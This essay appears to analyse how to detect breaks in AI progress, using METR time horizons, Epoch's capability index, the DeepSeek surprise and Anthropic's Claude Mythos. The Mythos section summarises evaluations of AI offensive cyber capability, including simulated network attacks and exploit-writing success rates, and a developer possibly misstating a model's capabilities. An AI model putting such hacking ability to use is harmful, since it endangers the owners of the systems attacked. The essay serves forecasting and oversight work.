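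The score of o1 in December 2024 was clear evidence of a jump, but not yet of a lasting change of pace. In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues published METR's first paper on time horizons, which suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four during 2024. It was the earliest of these studies to report a faster pace, and came six months after the first reasoning models.

Six months was still early enough to be useful, because the faster pace continued for at least another year. But the warning was tentative, and Epoch's comparison of eight curves didn't strongly support it until more than a year later.

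### Why capability is getting harder to measure

As a benchmark saturates, its scores measure capability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% implies an Epoch index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The S-shaped curve relating the two scores is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same error in the test result becomes an error about five times as large on the index. If the index rises 14 points a year, 0.75 points is less than three weeks of progress and 4 points is more than three months. The post warns that its exact curves depend on very simplified assumptions, but any S-shaped curve flattens near the top.

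Time horizons have a similar problem. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours was therefore longer than most of the tasks used to measure it, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Timing a skilled person on a two-week task is slow and expensive. Cotra, who works at METR, says the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for them.

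METR responded by revising its tests. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated rate of progress rose considerably. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, put the new rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The revision may have corrected an underestimate, but an analyst who compared new figures with old ones could have mistaken the revision for a jump in capability. It is safer to rescore the older models on the new tasks before comparing slopes.

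In November 2026 METR published a further update with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the February estimate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 75 hours by late November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the February interval, gives about 33 hours, which is much closer to 27. Opus 4.6's horizon may therefore have been nearer five hours than 12, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests.

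The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. Depending on the assumptions, the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too short by the same factor, the ratio between any two stays the same, and so does the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and asked METR for it.

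Comparison with human performance is also becoming less useful. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's programming and optimisation tasks. The remaining gaps are in work that needs judgement, which METR has started to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tests cover abilities that the older measures miss, but experts have to mark them because no program can, and they lack the long record of scores needed to draw a trend.

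### Epoch's Bayesian index

Epoch AI began calculating its index with a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. Barry (2026), writing with Emilia Álvarez in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the scores. This produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each roughly consistent with the data. If one AI model comes out ahead of another in 95% of these sets, the probability that it is more capable is about 95%.

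An analyst looking for a trend break could calculate the slopes before and after a date in every set and report how often the pace increased by, say, half. This would give the reader a probability, which is more useful than knowing that a ratio of 1.95 missed a threshold of 2. The probability would still depend on the choice of benchmarks and on the assumption that one number can describe a model.

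It also depends on small technical choices, such as how the modeller handles perfect scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). On the S-shaped curve, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so the modeller has to replace perfect scores with something slightly lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. The strongest models get the most perfect scores, so this choice matters most at the frontier, where an analyst is looking for a jump.

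Splitting the index into several abilities could reveal a jump that an average hides. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, separates fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, acting as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. But four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, and some forecast dates for AI overtaking people moved by months or even years as a result. Splitting the index makes it less stable because each model has so few scores.

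### Signs of a second break in 2026

The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic would be a second break, because almost all of its baseline period falls after the 2024 bend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. However, METR reported that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible explanations.

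Public measurements did not show a second break by the summer. Epoch's reasoning line was still straight in June 2026. By mid-August no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored on 9 June, although the trend line had risen to 164.5, so an analyst might have suspected a slowdown, as in April 2024. Growth in time horizons showed no clear change during the year either. The estimate after METR's earlier revision was tenfold growth a year, which is also one doubling every 3.6 months.

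Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. (The 179.4 in Kaplan's article comes from Anthropic's own version of the index.) They described the score as above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Epoch's earlier trend line, extended to that week, gives 168, with the upper edge of its prediction interval at 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the normal range.

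Epoch drew that line before it switched to the Bayesian method, and the new score came out a week after the switch, so the change of method may explain some of the six-point gap. Recalculating the old line with the new method would remove that doubt. Analysts will have to wait for several more record-setting models to learn whether the change in pace is lasting.

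## Judging indirect clues, with DeepSeek as the test

Test scores show how good a developer's published models are, but an analyst predicting which company will approach the frontier next has to start earlier, with indirect evidence such as chip purchases, job advertisements and government awards. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test of how much such evidence is worth. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. R1 surprised people because a little-known Chinese company had come close to the American leaders, apparently at very low cost.

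### What the public could see before the crash

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015. In 2021 High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, then widely considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), published on 23 May 2023, described the purchase and cited a report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 advanced chips. In it, Liang said that the new company was aiming for human-level AI and had started hiring in late 2022.

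DeepSeek then began to publish. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) counts five main papers from January 2024 onwards, while Angelo Calvello, in Institutional Investor, counts more than ten before R1. The most revealing release was DeepSeek V2, an open-weight model released on 6 May 2024. Patel and Nishball analysed it the next day for the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (2024). By their figures, V2 beat Meta's Llama 3 70B with a fifth of the training compute and came fairly close to GPT-4 with a twentieth. They pointed out that DeepSeek had designed a new architecture instead of copying a Western one, and concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive.

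V2's price was another clue. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, gives it as 1 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text), about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price. A low price is ambiguous, because a company can sell at a loss to win customers. But Patel and Nishball estimated that, at the speed DeepSeek claimed, a server with eight chips could earn about $50 an hour and cost about $15 an hour to run, so the price could be profitable. This was probably due to a new design DeepSeek had published, which needed only 5% to 13% of the usual memory for part of the work of answering. The price was therefore much better evidence of technical progress than an unexplained discount.

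DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3 on 26 December, with a report that put V3's training cost at $5.576 million. It released R1 itself on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) calls R1 the first publicly released model to match the reasoning behaviour of OpenAI's models.

### Who noticed and who did not

SemiAnalysis left the clearest dated record, an assessment from almost nine months before the crash. Programmers noticed DeepSeek at about the same time. Calvello quotes a Reddit user who wrote in June 2024 that DeepSeek's coding models were among the best open ones available, and a Bloomberg columnist who reported that a new version had impressed much of the technical community. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as formidable as Chinese drones and electric cars. All these people had used the models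 or read the papers.

Some Pentagon staff had used them too. According to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), military personnel began downloading DeepSeek's code in the autumn of 2024. Security teams did not object, because they did not realise that it came from China. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* treats the early use as a sign that some national security staff knew what DeepSeek could do. But there is no public sign that these users warned anyone about the program.

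Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. One observer, Chau (2025), never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024, according to an excerpt from *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* in the newsletter From the New World.

### Testing the Jamestown indicators

Soon after the crash, Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* argued that outsiders might have predicted DeepSeek's success from its government recognition, its proximity to leading research institutes, and its network of affiliated companies with technical expertise.

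The main example of government recognition is the "high-tech enterprise" label, which makes a company eligible for tax breaks and other support. A High-Flyer company in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, received it in 2020 and again in 2023. Across Zhejiang, 8,463 companies received the label in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023, so the label alone could not have singled out the High-Flyer company as the one that would produce a breakthrough.

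The label's likelihood ratio depends on which companies the analyst compares. Suppose Zhejiang has 3 million companies and any company capable of a breakthrough would have the label. Only 0.44% of the other companies have it, so the likelihood ratio is about 227. That figure exaggerates how useful the label is, because almost all the companies it rules out are shops, restaurants and small factories that nobody suspected of building advanced AI.

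Comparing companies that already train large models is more useful. Suppose China has 50 of them, and five will publish in the next year a model within six months of the American frontier, so the base rate is 10%. The table compares the label with two other clues. Its figures are invented, except for the total of five companies with 10,000 advanced chips, which is in line with 于's article.

| Clue | Successful companies with it (of 5) | Other companies with it (of 45) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after the clue |
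|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High-tech enterprise" label | 5 | 40 | 1.1 | 11% |
| At least 10,000 advanced chips | 3 | 2 | 13.5 | 60% |
| Published model that scores near the frontier | 4 | 2 | 18 | 67% |

The label raises the probability by about one percentage point, while a strong published model raises it from 10% to 67%. The 67% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If nine of the unsuccessful companies had also published high scores, perhaps by training their models for the tests, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4 and the probability to 31%. Even then, a strong published model would be much better evidence than the label.

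The published model is also a later clue, because a company that has released one is already most of the way to success. V2 came out less than nine months before the crash, whereas 于's article about the chips appeared 20 months before it. An analyst could reasonably have used the chips to decide which companies to follow, then waited for a strong model before telling anyone to act.

The remaining Jamestown indicators are mostly weak. DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a national data-security standard, which is little evidence of its ability to train models. The plan for that standard is dated 21 March 2023, but Jamestown Foundation says the company was not founded until May. Either the list of drafters changed later or one of the dates is wrong, so it is unclear when anyone could have used this clue. The research site that High-Flyer's AI company took in Beijing in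 November 2023 shared an address with Google, Intel and part of Alibaba. The network of affiliates did provide one strong clue, that an affiliate owned the chips, but the number of affiliates adds little to it.

The researchers' careers may be more informative than the company's address. Zegart and Johnston traced 211 of the 223 people who contributed to DeepSeek's five papers and found that 53 had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its affiliated institutes. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 system card. Outsiders could have looked up many of these names in early 2024.

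This indicator has two problems. Zegart and Johnston studied DeepSeek because it had succeeded, and did not check whether less successful Chinese developers had equally good researchers. Their database may also combine records from different people with the same name. It shows Liang moving between China and the United States several times, whereas ChinaTalk's interview describes a career entirely in China.

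### Why DeepSeek came as a surprise

A lack of information explains very little of the surprise. Chinese journalists had described DeepSeek's chips, ambitions and Beijing office by the end of 2023, and SemiAnalysis covered V2 in English within a day. Some information reached English readers late, such as ChinaTalk's translation, which appeared months after the original interview. The size of DeepSeek's chip supply was also unclear, but anyone could download V2 and see that it was good without knowing that figure.

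In response to the objection that DeepSeek would have been very hard to find in 2023, The Cipher Brief argues that analysts who followed Chinese AI policy would have been watching Hangzhou, which offers developers up to 250 million yuan a year in computing vouchers. But Hangzhou has thousands of technology companies. A list of the few Chinese organisations with 10,000 advanced chips would have narrowed the search much further.

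Too little attention is a better explanation, at least for the government. Calvello blames three assumptions: that America's technical lead was insurmountable, that raising billions of dollars protected a company from rivals, and that export controls would hold China back. These resemble the "poverty of expectations" that the foreword to Wohlstetter's book blamed for Pearl Harbor. An official who held these assumptions would dismiss V2 as a cheap Chinese imitation, even after reading an accurate report about it. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, Zegart calls the episode a near miss and says the government's surprise should worry everyone.

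Investors may also have overreacted to progress that was roughly on trend. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, V3 scores 94.1 on a combined measure and GPT-4o scores 95.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3, so V3 was almost exactly as far behind as an analyst would have expected. R1 was closer, at near the short end of Epoch AI's range. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it came out 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

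Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, suggest why R1 came so quickly. Training models to reason was a new technique, so a developer could still make large gains with little computing power. They expected the gap to widen again as the easy gains ran out. They also point out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 that was cheaper and, on the few benchmarks Google reported, better, though it attracted far less attention.

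DeepSeek's efficiency is harder to dismiss as normal progress. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, or tenfold according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4, so the expected reduction was fivefold at the slower rate and fifteenfold at the faster rate. The actual reduction was twentyfold. V2 was somewhat weaker than GPT-4, which accounts for part of the difference, but DeepSeek was probably ahead of the trend on cost in May 2024.

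V3's reported training cost of about $5.6 million alarmed investors. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. As its report stated, this left out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The two figures are compatible because the first is the rental cost of a single training run and the second is the price of all the equipment. The mistake was to compare DeepSeek's rental cost with what American companies were spending on entire data centres.

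Investors could have read that explanation a month before the crash. Mok reports that Nvidia's shares fell 18% on 27 January and rose about 9% the next day. That left them roughly 11% below their earlier price. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* (2025) also reports a partial recovery later that week. Patel and colleagues saw rental prices for Nvidia's chips rising, the opposite of what a collapse in demand would cause. Spending also kept growing over the longer term, as Anthropic's computing bill shows.

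The recovery makes the crash a poor measure of how far AI had advanced. The fear may still have been reasonable at the time, since cheaper training could have reduced demand for chips. Inattention best explains why Washington had no warning, and overreaction best explains why the market fell so far. Inattention also contributed to the overreaction, because people who had ignored DeepSeek for a year did not know what normal progress looked like and mistook a year of it for a sudden leap.

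### The next DeepSeek, and the current gap

The Jamestown Foundation predicted that a company with "a similar network of beneficial affiliations" would probably cause the next "DeepSeek event". The nearest thing to such an event so far was Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the release caused anxiety in Silicon Valley. Three months later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it outscored the best models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

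The Jamestown Foundation did not define "similar" or "DeepSeek event" and set no deadline, so its prediction cannot be scored. Read loosely, the prediction was right. Moonshot is in Beijing, its founder studied at Tsinghua University, and Alibaba is one of its investors. Xiaomi, a large phone maker, has far more affiliates than DeepSeek had. But Baidu and Tencent also fit the description, as would almost any other Chinese company that could afford to train a frontier model, so the prediction could hardly have failed. Moonshot fits a stricter reading poorly, because it raised money from outside investors, while High-Flyer alone funded DeepSeek.

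A simple list of developers would have been more useful. Seven Chinese start-ups were building large models in July 2024, according to the interview that ChinaTalk translated, and Moonshot was one of them. An analyst who followed all seven would have been watching Moonshot two years before Kimi K3, though Xiaomi would not have been on the list.

How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on the measure. The world's best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons of open and closed models are good evidence of the gap.

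| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

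The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Training for the public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7%, reported in Stanford's annual AI Index. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the scores were rising.

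Raschka counts Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to match its score. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October, when it was 52 days behind. By 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, the lag was 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until a better open-weight model comes out. An analyst who measures the gap only on release days will therefore underestimate it.

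The choice of index also matters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 at launch on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Raschka used another of the firm's indexes, designed for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro only tied with Fable 5.1.

These comparisons exclude unreleased models. If Chinese developers have no unreleased models that match Anthropic's internal lead of three to six months, the real gap is six to nine months.

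### How to score a clue before the outcome is known

An analyst can use the steps below to judge a clue without knowing the outcome. The examples use what was public on 7 May 2024, the day after DeepSeek-V2 came out. Because they were chosen with hindsight, they illustrate the method but do not show that it would have worked.

1. Write down the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the question. For example: "By the end of May 2025, DeepSeek will publish a model that is at most six months behind the best American one on a named index."

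2. List the other candidates and estimate the base rate. The list should contain only organisations that could plausibly succeed, because a longer one makes every clue look stronger than it is. With five expected successes among 50 developers, the base rate is 10%.

3. Record when the clue became public and what it would cost to fake. High-Flyer's supercomputer was too expensive to be a bluff, and anyone could test V2.

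4. Count how many of the other candidates have the same clue. This puts an upper limit on its likelihood ratio, because a clue cannot appear before more than 100% of successes:

   highest possible likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ share of unsuccessful candidates with the clue

The analyst does not yet know which candidates will fail, but if successes are rare, the share of all candidates that have a clue is close to the share among those that will fail. If nine in ten candidates have a government label, the label's likelihood ratio cannot be much above 1.1, and the analyst can drop the label without further research.

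5. Estimate a range for the likelihood ratio and apply it to the base rate. With a range of 4 to 18 for a strong published model, V2 would have raised the probability from 10% to somewhere between 31% and 67%.

6. Check whether the clues have a common cause before combining them. V2's low price and its low memory use both came from the same new design, so they count as one clue. High-Flyer's chips are a partly separate clue, but a company with many chips is also more likely to publish a good model. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios in full would exaggerate the evidence.

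7. Decide in advance what would lower the estimate. For DeepSeek, this could have been poor results for V2 on private tests, or nine months without a better model.

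## Reading leaks, announcements and betting markets, with Claude Mythos as the test

Anyone who doubted DeepSeek's progress in 2024 could download V2 and test it. Most people never got to test Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. For 12 days in the spring of 2026, they had only a leaked draft to go on. Anthropic then announced the model but would not sell it to them. Nearly all the early evidence came from Anthropic, which stood to gain if people believed it.

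### What people knew before the announcement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and it published this estimate in December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time had dropped to 4.7 months. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 each year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9.

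AISI published the shorter doubling time only in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

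New products were another early sign. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. For most of 2025, reports of flaws found by AI had numbered in the single or double digits, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In the same week as the Opus release, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "high capability" for hacking. A security team that followed these launches already had good reason to install fixes faster.

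Neither launch pointed to the particular jump that followed. As late as March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at turning them into working attacks. By then, its staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. In the system card, its technical report on Mythos, Anthropic describes signs of very strong abilities during training. These led the company to hold a 24-hour safety review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before.

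On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. The draft called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and said it was far ahead of every other model in hacking. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported that a company spokesperson had confirmed the model existed and called it "a step change". Three days later, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year.

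On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving the model to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and said it had no plans for a general release.

| Signal | Available from | Who had it | Lead time before 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
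| Eight-month doubling time | December 2025 | Everyone | Three to four months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Everyone | About two months |
| 4.7-month doubling time | February 2026 | AISI | Five to nine weeks |
| Early version of Mythos | 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Six weeks |
| Partners' access to Mythos | March at the latest | Many of the Glasswing partners | Several weeks |
| Leaked draft | 26 March | Everyone | 12 days |
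| Private warnings | 29 March at the latest | Senior officials | At least nine days |

The public signals that came months ahead showed only that AI's hacking ability was rising fast. The first signal to mention Claude Mythos by name gave 12 days' warning, enough time for a security team to make its most urgent repairs but not to replace old systems.

Defenders had more time than the table suggests, because attackers could not buy Mythos on 7 April either. IAPS assumed that Chinese models were seven months behind and expected them to match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. By May, however, AISI had already tested an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that was close to the early version of Mythos in hacking ability. The announcement itself therefore gave security teams fairly early warning.

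### What the fall in share prices added

Shares in security companies fell the morning after the leak. Hargreaves Lansdown reported that by mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%. Investors were reacting to the same draft that everyone else had read, so treating the fall as separate evidence would count the draft twice.

A share price also combines a guess about the model with a guess about the security business. According to Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, the investment bank Stephens thought AI like Mythos might increase the threats companies face, not reduce their need for protection. On that view, a strong model could have pushed the same shares up. Another bank, Berenberg, expected only incremental advances, partly because Claude already had tools for finding flaws in code. It was wrong about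 exploiting flaws, an existing feature that suddenly became much more powerful.

### The "step change" against outside tests

AISI tested Mythos on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and reached 22 in its best run.

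The three completions are weaker evidence of a jump than they seem. If the two models were equally good and completed three of their 20 combined attempts, Mythos would have made all three completions about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is stronger evidence because it uses every attempt. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, since the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

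AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts. An analyst who logs only new model names would have missed the improvement in Mythos.

The broadest outside review was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June. It combined scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. That trend would have produced a model this good in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

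Epoch AI's review was independent, but some of its data came from developers. Epoch traced much of Mythos's lead to four tests or sets of tests, one of them Anthropic's own. It also took many of the other models' scores from the developers' reports.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in free use, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

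Anthropic's figures are consistent with that explanation. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source code. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos caused 595. But according to IAPS, Mythos costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. If both models processed similar amounts of text per attempt, Mythos found a little over twice as many mild crashes for about five times the money.

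The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos in exploiting flaws is far too large for cost to explain. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

In April Anthropic described a leap in both skills. By 22 May the claim was narrower. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) applied "step-change" specifically to developing exploits, the part that the outside evidence supports. In May AISI could not tell whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and both models had almost reached the limit of its tests.

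### The sceptics' case

Soon after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody could separate real concern from marketing while outsiders couldn't try the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in cybersecurity who wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. These doubts about the company's examples were reasonable, and AISI's test answered some of them because AISI chose the task and set the conditions.

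AISLE, a start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that some of the ability existed before Mythos, at least for people who knew which code to check. It does not make the small models equal to Mythos, because recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided more concrete evidence. Mythos found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the result suggests that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws.

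Other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos and that GPT-5.5's launch had not caused a disaster. Some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to full marks. Epoch AI found a clear gap between the two models after adding harder tests and the version of Mythos that partners received.

The lack of disasters is weak evidence too. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin suggests that safeguards may be working, that criminals may be slow to change their methods, or that most break-ins have not come to light. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and had sounded alarmed when he covered the announcement. He notes that Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, then to 423 in April. He attributes the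 rise to both the new model and the software that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had built around it.

Wiblin also argues that the size of the jump hardly matters, since society has to respond to what AI can do now. That is right for a security team, which has the same repairs to make either way, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know whether progress has sped up. Wiblin thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities, and he withdrew his own description of it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had based that description on reports of serious flaws in every major operating system, but an attacker often has to combine several flaws to take over a well-protected machine.

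### How to discount a claim by an interested party

Anthropic had several reasons to make Mythos sound powerful. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes the company look technically ahead and supports its case for regulation. These incentives don't make the claim false, since a company with a real breakthrough would have them too.

How strongly a company's statement points to a jump depends on how often the company would say the same thing about an ordinary model. The figures in the table are invented and rest on the assumption that one in ten major launches is a jump.

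| Evidence | Appears before jumps | Appears before ordinary launches | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our most capable model yet" | 100% | 90% | 1.1 | 11% |
| "A step change" | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| The company withholds the model from general sale | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| An outside tester reports a first success on an established task | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |

Developers describe nearly every flagship model as their best, so that claim is almost worthless as evidence. "Step change" is slightly stronger evidence. An action that costs the company money, such as limiting a release, is stronger still, because a company with an ordinary model would usually prefer to sell it. One decision to present Mythos as dangerous could have produced both the strong wording and the limited release, so an analyst should not multiply their likelihood ratios as if the two were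 independent.

Even a costly action may have another explanation. The leaked draft described Mythos as expensive to run and not ready for general release, so a shortage of computing power could also have led Anthropic to limit access. The $100 million figure for free use is based on Anthropic's own prices, so the usage presumably cost the company less to provide.

Claims that outsiders can check later deserve more weight. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws it had found without helping attackers, so it published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw, and anyone can then check that the report matches the hash from April. Wiblin reasonably saw this as a sign of confidence, because outsiders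 would discover a bluff within months. But a matching hash proves only that Anthropic had the report in April. It doesn't show whether an older model could have found the same flaw.

A company's incentives also vary from one claim to the next. Anthropic calculated that its models' abilities had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line. If AI had caused the pace to double, Mythos could have crossed the company's own threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers and admitted that it could not show the public much of the evidence. An analyst should therefore consider that Anthropic may have exaggerated Mythos's hacking ability and may have understated its contribution to research.

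Insiders can exaggerate without meaning to mislead. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff several times credited Mythos with a major research contribution of its own. When the company checked, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. An excited employee who leaked the news before that check would have passed on the exaggerated version.

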